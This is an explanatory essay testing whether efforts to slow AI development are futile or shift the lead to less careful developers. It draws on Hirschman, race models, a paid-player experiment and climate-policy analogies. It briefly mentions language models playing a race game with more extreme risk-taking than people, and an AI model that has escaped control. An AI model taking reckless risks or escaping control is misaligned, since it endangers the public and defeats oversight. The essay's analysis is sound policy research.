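# Why efforts to slow AI may fail, and whether regulation favours less careful developers

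## The argument that restraint fails, and how to test it

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), restraint means any effort to reduce or delay AI development. A government might pause the training of large models, cap the computing power used to train them, or ban some kinds of system. A company might set its own limits. People who ask for restraint on safety grounds fear that AI will become more capable faster than anyone learns to control it, and some think the result could be human extinction.

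Some people who share that fear still oppose restraint. They think it will fail because of the money and power at stake, and that rules binding only careful developers will put careless ones ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander raised the worry in August 2022, in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community", roughly as people building AI and people worried about it did then. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarised his reasons before answering them. In Grace's summary, a safety campaign would mostly slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless developers would get there first. Others compare pausing AI with degrowth, the campaign for smaller economies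 in rich countries. A commenter on *pausing ai vs degrowth in rich countries* replied that two arguments of similar form need not have the same conclusion.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Building more capable AI pays so well, in money and in power, that many developers will not stop.
2. The developers who do stop are the most careful ones.
3. When they stop, the lead passes to others.
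4. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on who leads.

Conclusion: restraint will do little to reduce the amount of AI in the world, and will make that AI more dangerous.

Here, a less careful developer is one that accepts more risk for the same capability. This depends on the company's conduct and cannot be inferred from its nationality. Premise 2 is most plausible when restraint is voluntary, because developers then slow down out of conscience. A law binds every developer it covers, careful or not, so premise 2 then depends on the further claim that developers inside the jurisdiction are more careful than those outside.

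Premise 3 assumes that one company or country holds back while its rivals continue. If all the leading developers accept the same limit, no rival is obviously placed to take the lead, unless a follower catches up. Many people inside the industry accept this part of the argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, because no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped.

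The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the fullest recent version of the argument in *Press Play To Continue*. If only the United States pauses, he argues, computing power, capital and talent will eventually regroup elsewhere and restart the same work. The new hosts would have seen what a political backlash can do, and democratic voters might well have no influence over them. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that declined to join could become the haven for everyone who wanted to carry on. Leicht thinks politicians under electoral pressure would pass a domestic ban and leave the treaty for later, because the ban would be so much quicker to pass.

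The four premises do not show that safety-minded developers should build faster, though some people draw that conclusion. That conclusion requires at least one more premise, that careful developers can speed up without making everyone else speed up too.

### Futility and backfire

The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The futility claim (premise 1) is that restraint will not change the amount of AI that developers build, because the incentives are too strong. The backfire claim (premises 2 to 4) is that restraint increases danger, because it shifts the lead to less careful developers.

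The economist Albert Hirschman drew this distinction in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of the arguments made against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. He had already named three of these arguments in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture taken from the book's first chapter. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, the futility thesis that it will leave society's deep structure unchanged, and the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Hirschman remarked that it is difficult to argue both perversity and futility, and that the two arguments generally come from different critics.

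The same difficulty applies to AI. If a pause changes nothing, whoever led before it still leads after it. The lead can change only if at least one leading developer actually slows down, despite having much the same financial incentives as everyone else. So anyone who relies on premise 2 accepts that the incentives in premise 1 can sometimes be overcome.

A reviewer for the conservative magazine Chronicles denied that the two theses conflict, arguing that a welfare programme could be too small to lift anyone out of poverty and still pass a good deal of money to its middle-class administrators. Similarly, if a country halted its own AI training runs and every one of them restarted abroad, the world would have as much AI as before, but different people would be making it.

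The useful measure here is leakage, the share of a restricted activity that reappears among those the rule does not bind. If leakage is 100%, the futility claim is right, at least about the total amount of activity. Whether the rule also backfires, by increasing danger, depends on who takes up the work. It can backfire even when leakage is below 100%. Suppose a rule removes 100 units of risky training and 60 of them reappear elsewhere. Total activity falls by 40 units, but danger still rises if each unit that moves becomes more than about 1.7 times as risky.

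Leicht can hold both claims without contradiction because they concern different outcomes. Leicht thinks the campaign for a pause will probably fail in Congress, and that if some version did pass, it would be a bad one. Leicht explicitly says that a government could shut down the supply chain for advanced AI if it accepted the consequences, and so rejects the strong futility claim. But because the two claims are separate, evidence that the campaign is politically weak doesn't show that a successful pause would be harmful. Leicht also makes a jeopardy argument. Private companies in liberal democracies currently lead the field, and Leicht would rather keep that arrangement than risk an unknown replacement.

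The two claims also differ in how much they would prove. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, pointed out that telling people an attractive action will have no important consequences gives them a much weaker reason against it than telling them it will do harm. A futile campaign for a pause wastes effort and perhaps some goodwill, whereas one that backfires makes a disaster more likely. For anyone whose main concern is safety, the case against restraint must therefore rest mainly on the backfire claim, which is also harder to establish. Testing the futility claim requires comparing how much developers built with how much they would have built otherwise. Testing the backfire claim requires that comparison too, but also identifying who gained and finding some evidence about how they behave.

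Hirschman doubted that perverse effects were nearly as common as people alleged. Compulsory seatbelts may make some drivers less vigilant and so cause some accidents, but total deaths are unlikely to rise; usually "some positive margin" of the intended benefit survives. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly concluded that the three objections are often speculative in more recent policy debates, though evidence sometimes supports them. This doesn't refute the backfire claim about AI. Hirschman granted that perverse effects do occur, and one reason he thought them rare was that governments make policy in small repeated steps, so they can notice and correct mistakes. That reason is weaker if a lost lead in AI is hard to regain.

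Hirschman also criticised reformers. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he told them to take such objections seriously, without searching endlessly for every conceivable perverse effect, and to stop claiming that disaster would follow if they did not get their way. Advocates of a pause can hardly follow the last piece of advice, since their main argument is that disaster could follow without one.

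### The size of the incentives

Premise 1 is hard to dispute on the sums involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure for a year earlier and more than it took in the whole first half of 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). The company still made an operating loss, and its growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Investors put money in mostly for the profit they expect later.

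Anthropic's spending commitments may matter more than its revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the company has promised $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models). The $895.4 billion alone equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with obligations that large has to keep growing to meet them, and cannot easily sell less for a year or two while it does more safety research.

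Companies and investors in the wider economy have made the same bet. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg analysis, puts expected AI spending by the six largest cloud companies at more than $850 billion in 2026, up 83% on the year before. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has gained nearly $32 trillion in value, and ten AI-related firms account for over half of that gain. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the index in October. In July, Axios had put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, with a record third of American wealth dependent on those shares. The two estimates probably differ partly because Bianco's list includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. On either count,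 politicians know that a serious slowdown would hit the savings of many people who have never thought about AI safety.

One episode in the Bloomberg analysis counts against the view that restraint is futile. American shares fell sharply in the week of the November 2026 midterm elections because investors feared that newly elected Democrats might slow the building of data centres. Those who sold evidently thought that politics could reduce how much AI gets built, or at least delay it enough to cost them money.

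Grace's answer to premise 1 is that large incentives are still finite. She suspected that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they see a rule as worthless if it fails to stop every project. She gave examples of obviously valuable technologies that people slowed over safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Grace also argued that economic incentives can be surprisingly weak even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

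These cases show that "someone will always build it" is false as a general law, but they are a less convincing guide to AI in 2026. Strep vaccines and gene editing never had half of a national stock market behind them, and several items on Grace's list have benefits that come slowly or go mainly to people with little power. The incentives behind AI are stronger than most that restraint has overcome, but the totals do not show how much stronger they would need to be for restraint to fail.

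### An invented example

The backfire claim is easier to assess with an example, which uses invented numbers to show how the risks combine. Two developers are competing to build a system powerful enough to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 5% if the careful one leads and 20% if the careless one does. If the careful developer has a 70% chance of leading, the total risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%, or 9.5%.

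| What happens | Chance the careful developer leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if the careless one leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 0.7 | 5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| The careful developer slows alone | 0.4 | 5% | 20% | 14.0% |
| It slows alone, and the delay makes both safer | 0.4 | 2% | 15% | 9.8% |
| A rule binds both, with the same gain in safety | 0.7 | 2% | 15% | 5.9% |

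The second row shows the backfire claim on its own. The damage equals the fall in the careful developer's chance of leading (0.3) multiplied by the gap between the two risks (15 percentage points), which gives 4.5 points. The damage is large only if both factors are large. If the careless developer's risk were 8% instead of 20%, the same fall in the careful developer's chance of leading would add less than one point.

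In the third row, researchers use the delay to make systems safer, and the total is 9.8%, barely worse than if nobody had slowed down. The result depends on how far the careful developer's chance of leading falls. Had it fallen only to 0.5, unilateral restraint would have reduced the total to 8.5%; the break-even point is about 0.42. The result also depends on whether safety research spreads. If the careful developer's risk drops to 2% but the careless one learns nothing and its risk stays at 20%, the total is 12.8%.

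Coordinated restraint does much better, at 5.9%, and its entire advantage over the third row comes from keeping the odds at 0.7. That is an assumption, because the careless developer might cheat on a rule that binds both developers on paper, or a third company might overtake them both. The arithmetic also fixes the developers' choices in advance, while formal models of technology races treat those choices more carefully. The futility claim has no separate row because a measure that changes nobody's behaviour leaves the total at 9.5%.

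### What to ask of an actual case

The probabilities for real pauses, laws and promises are unknown, but one can still work out which row each resembles. The first step is to identify which developers the restraint bound and which it left free. A law that covers every company selling in a large market may bind foreign developers as well as domestic ones, whereas a company's promise binds only that company, and only while it keeps the promise.

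The next question is what moved. Customers can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon, so their switching is weak evidence about who will build the most capable model next year. The movement of chips, researchers, capital or training runs would be much stronger evidence that the lead was shifting. The speed of the shift also matters, because Leicht claims only that development would *eventually* regroup elsewhere. A pause would give five years to make AI safer if regrouping took that long, but very little time if it took three months.

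The remaining question is whether the developers who gained were less careful than those who lost. People who make the backfire argument often assume so, particularly when the gainer is foreign, but the danger depends on it being true. Establishing it requires evidence of conduct: what tests a developer runs before releasing a model, how well it protects the model from theft, and whether it has ever held one back.

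## Race models and an experiment with paired players

In the two-developer calculation, each developer's carefulness was fixed, but real developers probably consider what their rivals are doing when they decide how careful to be. If a careful developer slows down, a careless one might slow down too because it no longer has to hurry, or it might cut more corners to take the lead. Formal models of technology races can help determine which response is more likely, and under what conditions.

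### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, cited by many later papers, in which several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, since the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

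A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows anybody's capability, including its own. Both start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. But its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. The team gains overall, and the other team has the same incentive to cut. The incentive disappears only when safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and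 loss are equal. At that point the winner is as likely to cause a disaster as to succeed, and neither team has improved its odds of winning. Each expects a payoff of 0.25, when both would have expected 0.5 at complete safety.

The general formula for uninformed teams is *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, with *s* capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

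| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every race in the table is safer with less enmity and more dangerous with more teams. A larger μ also reduces risk, because skimping on safety then helps a team little compared with skill. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to skimp to stay in front.

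Later papers differ on how the number of teams affects risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case, provided that nobody values victory more than survival. It assumes that every player ends up with a product, and that the least restrained product determines the risk for all. With many rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the contest, so a player gains less by loosening restraint. In a numerical example where each player values victory at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, but a small technical edge nearly decides the contest, the risk is about 42% with two players and 32% with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gets the opposite result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms, with more of the pool going to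 speed as the number of firms grows. Because the result depends on such assumptions, policy should not be based on the number of developers alone.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a rule that binds only one team, but their assumptions let us work out its effect. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with enmity at 1, meaning that each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Without a rule, the stronger team wins, and its safety level equals its lead, because any more safety would let the weaker team overtake it. If its lead is 0.8, the risk of disaster is 20%. Now suppose a law forces only the stronger team to be completely safe. The weaker team can then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, and with enmity at 1 it will. The law therefore backfires, raising the risk to about 80%.

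But with a lead of 0.2, the same law reduces the risk from 80% to 20%. Without the law, the leader would skimp heavily on safety to hold off such a close rival, whereas under it the weaker team can win with safety just under 0.8. Averaged over randomly drawn leads, binding the stronger team reduces the risk from 67% to 33%. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, binding one team reduces the risk from 50% to about 12%, because the other team's best choice is to raise its safety to about 0.82.

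So in this model the one-sided rule does harm when it holds back a leader that was careful because it was comfortably ahead, but it helps in a close race. People who fear a backfire usually have in mind an unregulated developer that is careless by disposition. These calculations leave out that possibility, because Armstrong and colleagues give all their teams the same attitude to risk.

### When regulation helps, and when it doesn't

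Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) argue in *To regulate or not* that a rule that binds everyone can also be a mistake. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. SAFE developers pay for precautions at every step. UNSAFE developers skip them and move faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts SAFE and then copies its rival's last move. Developers share a small income at each step, and the first to finish takes a large prize.

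The outcome depends heavily on the number of steps to the prize. In a short race, the prize outweighs everything earned on the way. For example, a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps is worth 100 per step, while the market at each step is worth only 4. Two conditions then determine the outcome. They depend on *v*, the speed of UNSAFE developers relative to SAFE ones, and *p*, the chance that an UNSAFE developer suffers a setback.

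If everyone plays UNSAFE, they finish *v* times as fast but keep their gains with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better playing SAFE when (1 − *p*) × *v* is less than 1, that is, when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*v*. Each developer has a stronger incentive to play UNSAFE than the group does, because an UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one, while a SAFE developer wins half at best. As a result, SAFE play spreads through the population only when *p* exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*v*).

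If UNSAFE developers move 1.5 times as fast as SAFE ones, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the chance of a setback lies between them, regulation helps, because the developers would all be better off SAFE but tend towards UNSAFE. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that they choose SAFE without regulation. Below 33%, forcing them to be SAFE makes them worse off on average. If UNSAFE developers move twice as fast, the thresholds rise to 50% and about 83%. Adding more teams widens the range in which regulation helps, since a single UNSAFE team can take the prize from all the others.

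In a long race, such as one of a million steps, the prize matters little compared with the income earned along the way. SAFE developers then tend to prevail even where more risk-taking would bring higher payoffs, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk in those cases. In long races, the chance that inspectors catch UNSAFE developers also matters more than speed.

Regulation does "harm" in this model when it lowers the developers' average earnings. This differs from the claim that regulation backfires, because the regulated race has fewer setbacks and no development moves to a less careful rival. Han and colleagues also try a version in which developers share one another's setbacks. The short-race results hold, but this version also excludes harm to bystanders. If a disaster also hurt people outside the industry, society would want safe development even at some chances of a setback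 below 33%, and the range in which regulation does harm would shrink.

### What paid players did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into a race much like this one. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing one competitor for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more that round, earning 2.4 units against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them.

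At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither. Participants played Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, even though under the 90% maximum two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8. The researchers later added a group with a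 10% maximum, which played Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more often than in the other groups, though the difference was modest.

The findings about competition are exploratory, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. The clearest finding is that players followed their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe and the two players were about level, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

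The effect of falling behind depends on what the player had just done, so it is more complicated than the paper's title suggests. This interaction is statistically significant (coefficient 0.466, p = 0.011). The table converts the coefficients into probabilities. For a player who would have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe when level, it shows the chance when one step behind.

| Moves in the previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
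|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% |
| Own Safe, rival's Unsafe | 52% |
| Own Unsafe, rival's Safe | 46% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% |

After playing Safe, players were more likely to play Unsafe next if they were behind, but this pattern was clear only when the rival had also played Safe (coefficient −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). After playing Unsafe, they were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. In the simpler regressions, which leave out the interactions, players who were ahead also played Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly.

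Even the clearer effects shrink in the type of regression the researchers registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. The coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064). Some of the apparent reaction to a rival may therefore be a difference between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the estimates as causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the game.

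Companies may still behave like these players. If they do, and a rule puts a careful company behind, any voluntary restraint it shows becomes less likely to last once it has kept choosing Safe and seen a rival choose Unsafe. The careful developers in premise 2 might therefore not stop for long, which would limit how far the lead moved but also how much safety anyone gained.

Unlike a promise, a law prevents the company it binds from responding to a rival's Unsafe move with one of its own. The rival then sees one Safe move after another, and participants who had just seen a Safe move were less likely to choose Unsafe. The result that makes a promise look fragile thus also gives some reason to expect a binding rule to make the rival act more safely. This is only a suggestion, since no group in the experiment played under a rule that bound one player.

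An experiment with paid players can show that certain incentives are enough to produce some behaviour in ordinary people. It can't show how often companies face those incentives, and some features of this game are very unlike AI development. The setback hit only players who won or tied, so a player could avoid it by losing, whereas coming second would not protect a company from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Players also knew exactly how large the risk was and where their rival stood, and they had no shareholders, employees or regulators to answer to. A company with billions invested might be more cautious than someone playing for £2, or much less cautious. Every participant had a competitor, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. What Anthropic and other companies did when they fell behind is better evidence on the effect of competition.

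*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and reports that they adopt more extreme policies than people do. This may matter if companies leave more of their planning to AI, but for now people make these decisions.

### Rules that bind only some racers

Several recent papers model restraint by one party. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three identical companies that each put half of their compute into making AI more capable. At that pace, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

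If one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to that pace, the risk falls to about 4%. Unilateral restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that coordination would, which contradicts both the claim that restraint is futile and the claim that it backfires. But Gan notes that rivals' reactions depend on how the prize works, and that rivals may not slow down. The companies in the model are also equally careful, so a change of leader does not add to the risk.

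In Polborn's model, the least restrained player determines everyone's risk, so a rule that misses that player can help only if the player eases off voluntarily. His formulas imply that it might, because when its rival is restrained, it can show more restraint too and still be the favourite. In a contest where a technical edge matters less, two unregulated players run a risk of 6.7%. If a rule holds one of them to a level that carries a 3% risk, the other does best at a level that carries a risk of about 4.6%.

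The claim that regulation backfires has more support when applied to countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that restrains its own industry while a follower six months behind continues at full speed. In the model, some domestic rules, including a cap on the risk taken in any month, make the leader's programme safer but raise the risk to the world. These rules slow the leader late, when systems are already very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research yields only half as much knowledge as the leader's, which amounts to assuming that the country gaining ground is the less safe one.

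In the calibrated model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This figure, too, comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. The leader might therefore be able to pause for a few months without any permanent loss, but a pause of several years would require the follower's agreement or some way of slowing the follower.

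A leading firm may even choose to pause out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms racing while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of play it analyses, the firm behind always races. The firm ahead runs to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. Its lead allows it to pause without losing first place.

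Rules that bind only some companies can also backfire without any change of leader. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a supply chain where one company builds a general model and specialists adapt it for particular uses. If a weak safety standard binds only the specialists, the builder can spend less on safety and leave them to make up the difference. The finished product may then meet the standard but be less safe than it would have been with no rule. This happens in two of the three specialist markets in their numerical example. Suitable standards on both the builder and the specialists avoid the problem, and can leave both better off because each can rely on the other's effort.

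Much of this depends on how much the winner gains. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models mostly assume that the winner takes everything, although several advanced AI systems may coexist. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game in which the winner's advantage can be varied, and a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the advantage is small, coming second to a safe rival is nearly as good as winning, so a country has little reason to run the risk.

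Releasing second can even be useful. In the two-firm model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a strong first-mover advantage can push both firms to release AI too early. But when pre-release testing is unreliable and the firms' systems are similar, each may prefer to wait and learn from what happens to the other's customers. That only works if someone can withdraw a dangerous system after release. Choi and colleagues assume this is possible, but it may not be for a published AI model or one that has escaped control.

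## Climate policy: degrowth, cheap solar power and carbon leakage

Models of an AI race rely on assumptions about how rivals respond when a rule binds only one developer. Economists have had two decades to measure that response in climate policy, because some countries put a price on carbon while their competitors did not. Opponents of AI restraint also draw a broader lesson from climate policy. They argue that environmentalists who asked people to have less failed and engineers who made clean energy cheap succeeded, so anyone worried about AI should work on the technology and give up on restraint.

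### What degrowth writers propose

The environmentalists in this story advocate degrowth. *A response to Jonathan Aldred* (Parrique, 2026) defines it as "a downscaling of production and consumption to reduce ecological footprints", planned democratically and fairly while protecting people's wellbeing. *Degrowth can work* (Hickel, Kallis and colleagues, 2022) argues that rich countries should stop pursuing growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. These countries would scale down fossil fuels, mass-produced meat, fast fashion, advertising, cars and aviation, leaving more energy and materials for poorer countries that may still need to grow. They would also expand health care, education and public housing, shorten working hours and guarantee jobs.

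"Asking people to have less" therefore describes only part of the degrowth programme. Parrique once found at least 58 definitions of degrowth, according to Cox (2026) in *Anthropause*, and critics usually have in mind the ones that mention only decline. Cox favours degrowth but admits that the decline-only version is "not an easy idea to sell on its own".

Many degrowth writers want more clean technology as well. The job guarantee that Hickel and colleagues propose would train people to install renewable power and insulate buildings. Hickel (2023), in *On Technology and Degrowth*, rejects the idea that the movement leaves technology to its opponents. In *Accelerationist possibilities in an ecosocialist degrowth scenario* (2024), an essay on the website Resilience, he argues that degrowth would speed up the switch to clean energy. A growing economy already has its factories and engineers busy,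 he says, whereas one that stopped making private jets and sport utility vehicles could put the same people to work on trains, wind turbines and solar panels. No country has tried this, so nobody knows whether it would work. But it means that the success of solar power is hardly a defeat for people who wanted more solar power all along. (Someone could make the same argument about AI, where a limit on training larger models would free researchers and compute for safety work.)

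Degrowth advocates have so far failed to win power. Hickel and colleagues acknowledge that parties with degrowth ideas have done poorly in elections. Parrique calls degrowth "socially unacceptable but technically straightforward" and sees little chance that current leaders will adopt it. Expert support has not helped much. Cox cites a 2023 survey in which almost three-quarters of 789 climate-policy researchers preferred degrowth or no growth to "green growth", but says that the governments of rich countries remain fiercely opposed.

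This record is evidence for a weak form of the futility claim, that campaigns for restraint tend to lose. No such campaign has won, so we don't know from this record what would happen if one did. Hickel and colleagues expect a difficulty that AI developers would recognise, which they call the "first mover" problem. A country that gave up growth alone might lose capital, competitiveness and influence, so rich countries might have to act together.

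### How far clean energy has cut emissions

Solar costs have fallen by 89% since 2010, and onshore wind costs by 71% (SolarQuarter, 2026). *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), found that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025 (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). An 89% fall to that level implies a 2010 cost of around $400. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could have. Developers worldwide added over 500 gigawatts of solar that year, close to two-thirds of it in China, according to IRENA.

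Economists say that a country has decoupled when its economy grows faster than its emissions, and that the decoupling is absolute if emissions fall. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil carbon dioxide emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) included Australia, Germany and New Zealand among such countries. So the claim that a growing economy must emit more is false, at least for carbon over a decade.

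The 40 economies produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions, though, and the global total has barely changed. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Emissions fell in China, the United States and the European Union (EU), but rose by 4.4% in India. Much of the global decline came from oil, after the conflict with Iran disrupted supplies, while emissions from coal rose. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles prevented about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising demand would have caused. The project's scientists conclude that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough to bring about a lasting decline.

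Even so, it has made a difference. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

Degrowth writers reply that the cuts are too slow, and that some of the celebrated ones are less impressive than they look. Parrique cites Romania, where greenhouse gas emissions fell by 75% between 1990 and 2023. Most of the fall happened during recessions, above all when the communist economy collapsed. Emissions per person from making the goods that Romanians consume, including imports, rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 tonnes in 2023. Ireland's carbon emissions were about as high in 2023 as in 1995. Parrique adds that carbon may be the easiest problem to solve, since a country can replace its coal plants only once, and its use of land and materials may keep growing afterwards.

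He also gives a hypothetical example. An economy emits 100 million tonnes a year and has promised to reach 20 million in ten years, which requires a cut of about 15% every year. In the past, its emissions per unit of output have fallen by only 2.2% a year. If output keeps growing by 1% a year, emissions per unit have to fall about seven times as fast as before. If they keep falling at the past rate, output has to shrink by about 13% a year.

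Parrique considers both scenarios unlikely. In the second, the economy would shrink to a quarter of its original size in ten years. He estimates that to reach its 2030 climate target while growing by 2% a year, the EU would have to improve its carbon efficiency two to four times as fast as it did in the 2010s. With no speed-up, its economy would have to shrink by 2% a year to meet the target.

Clean energy has slowed the growth of emissions but not yet reversed it, twenty-six years after Germany began paying heavily for solar power, so saying that restraint lost and technology won exaggerates technology's success. People who think climate change will do most of its damage over a century can take some comfort from this progress, but someone who fears an AI disaster within ten years can take much less, because a technical solution that arrived as slowly as solar power did would come too late.

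### Who paid for cheap solar power

Solar panels became cheap largely because governments supported them. For decades they were too expensive for almost anyone but satellite operators, and governments paid for much of the early research. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000 a German law obliged grid operators to buy solar electricity at about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour and guaranteed that price for twenty years. That price was more than ten times what electricity from a new solar plant costs now. Many American states required power companies to get a rising share of their electricity from renewables, and the federal government gave solar investors a tax credit. Chinese manufacturers then used cheap loans and land from banks and local governments to build enormous factories, which supplied the demand that foreign subsidies had created.

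These policies worked because solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Each doubling of the total number ever made has cut the price by roughly a fifth. Manufacturers learn to waste less silicon, for example, and can spread the cost of better machines over more panels. But someone has to buy the expensive early panels, and governments made sure that someone did, so policy as well as technology made solar power cheap. Policy still matters now that panels are cheap. Dardour and colleagues note that in many countries the main obstacle to new projects is the cost of borrowing, and that investment in clean-technology factories has roughly halved since 2023.

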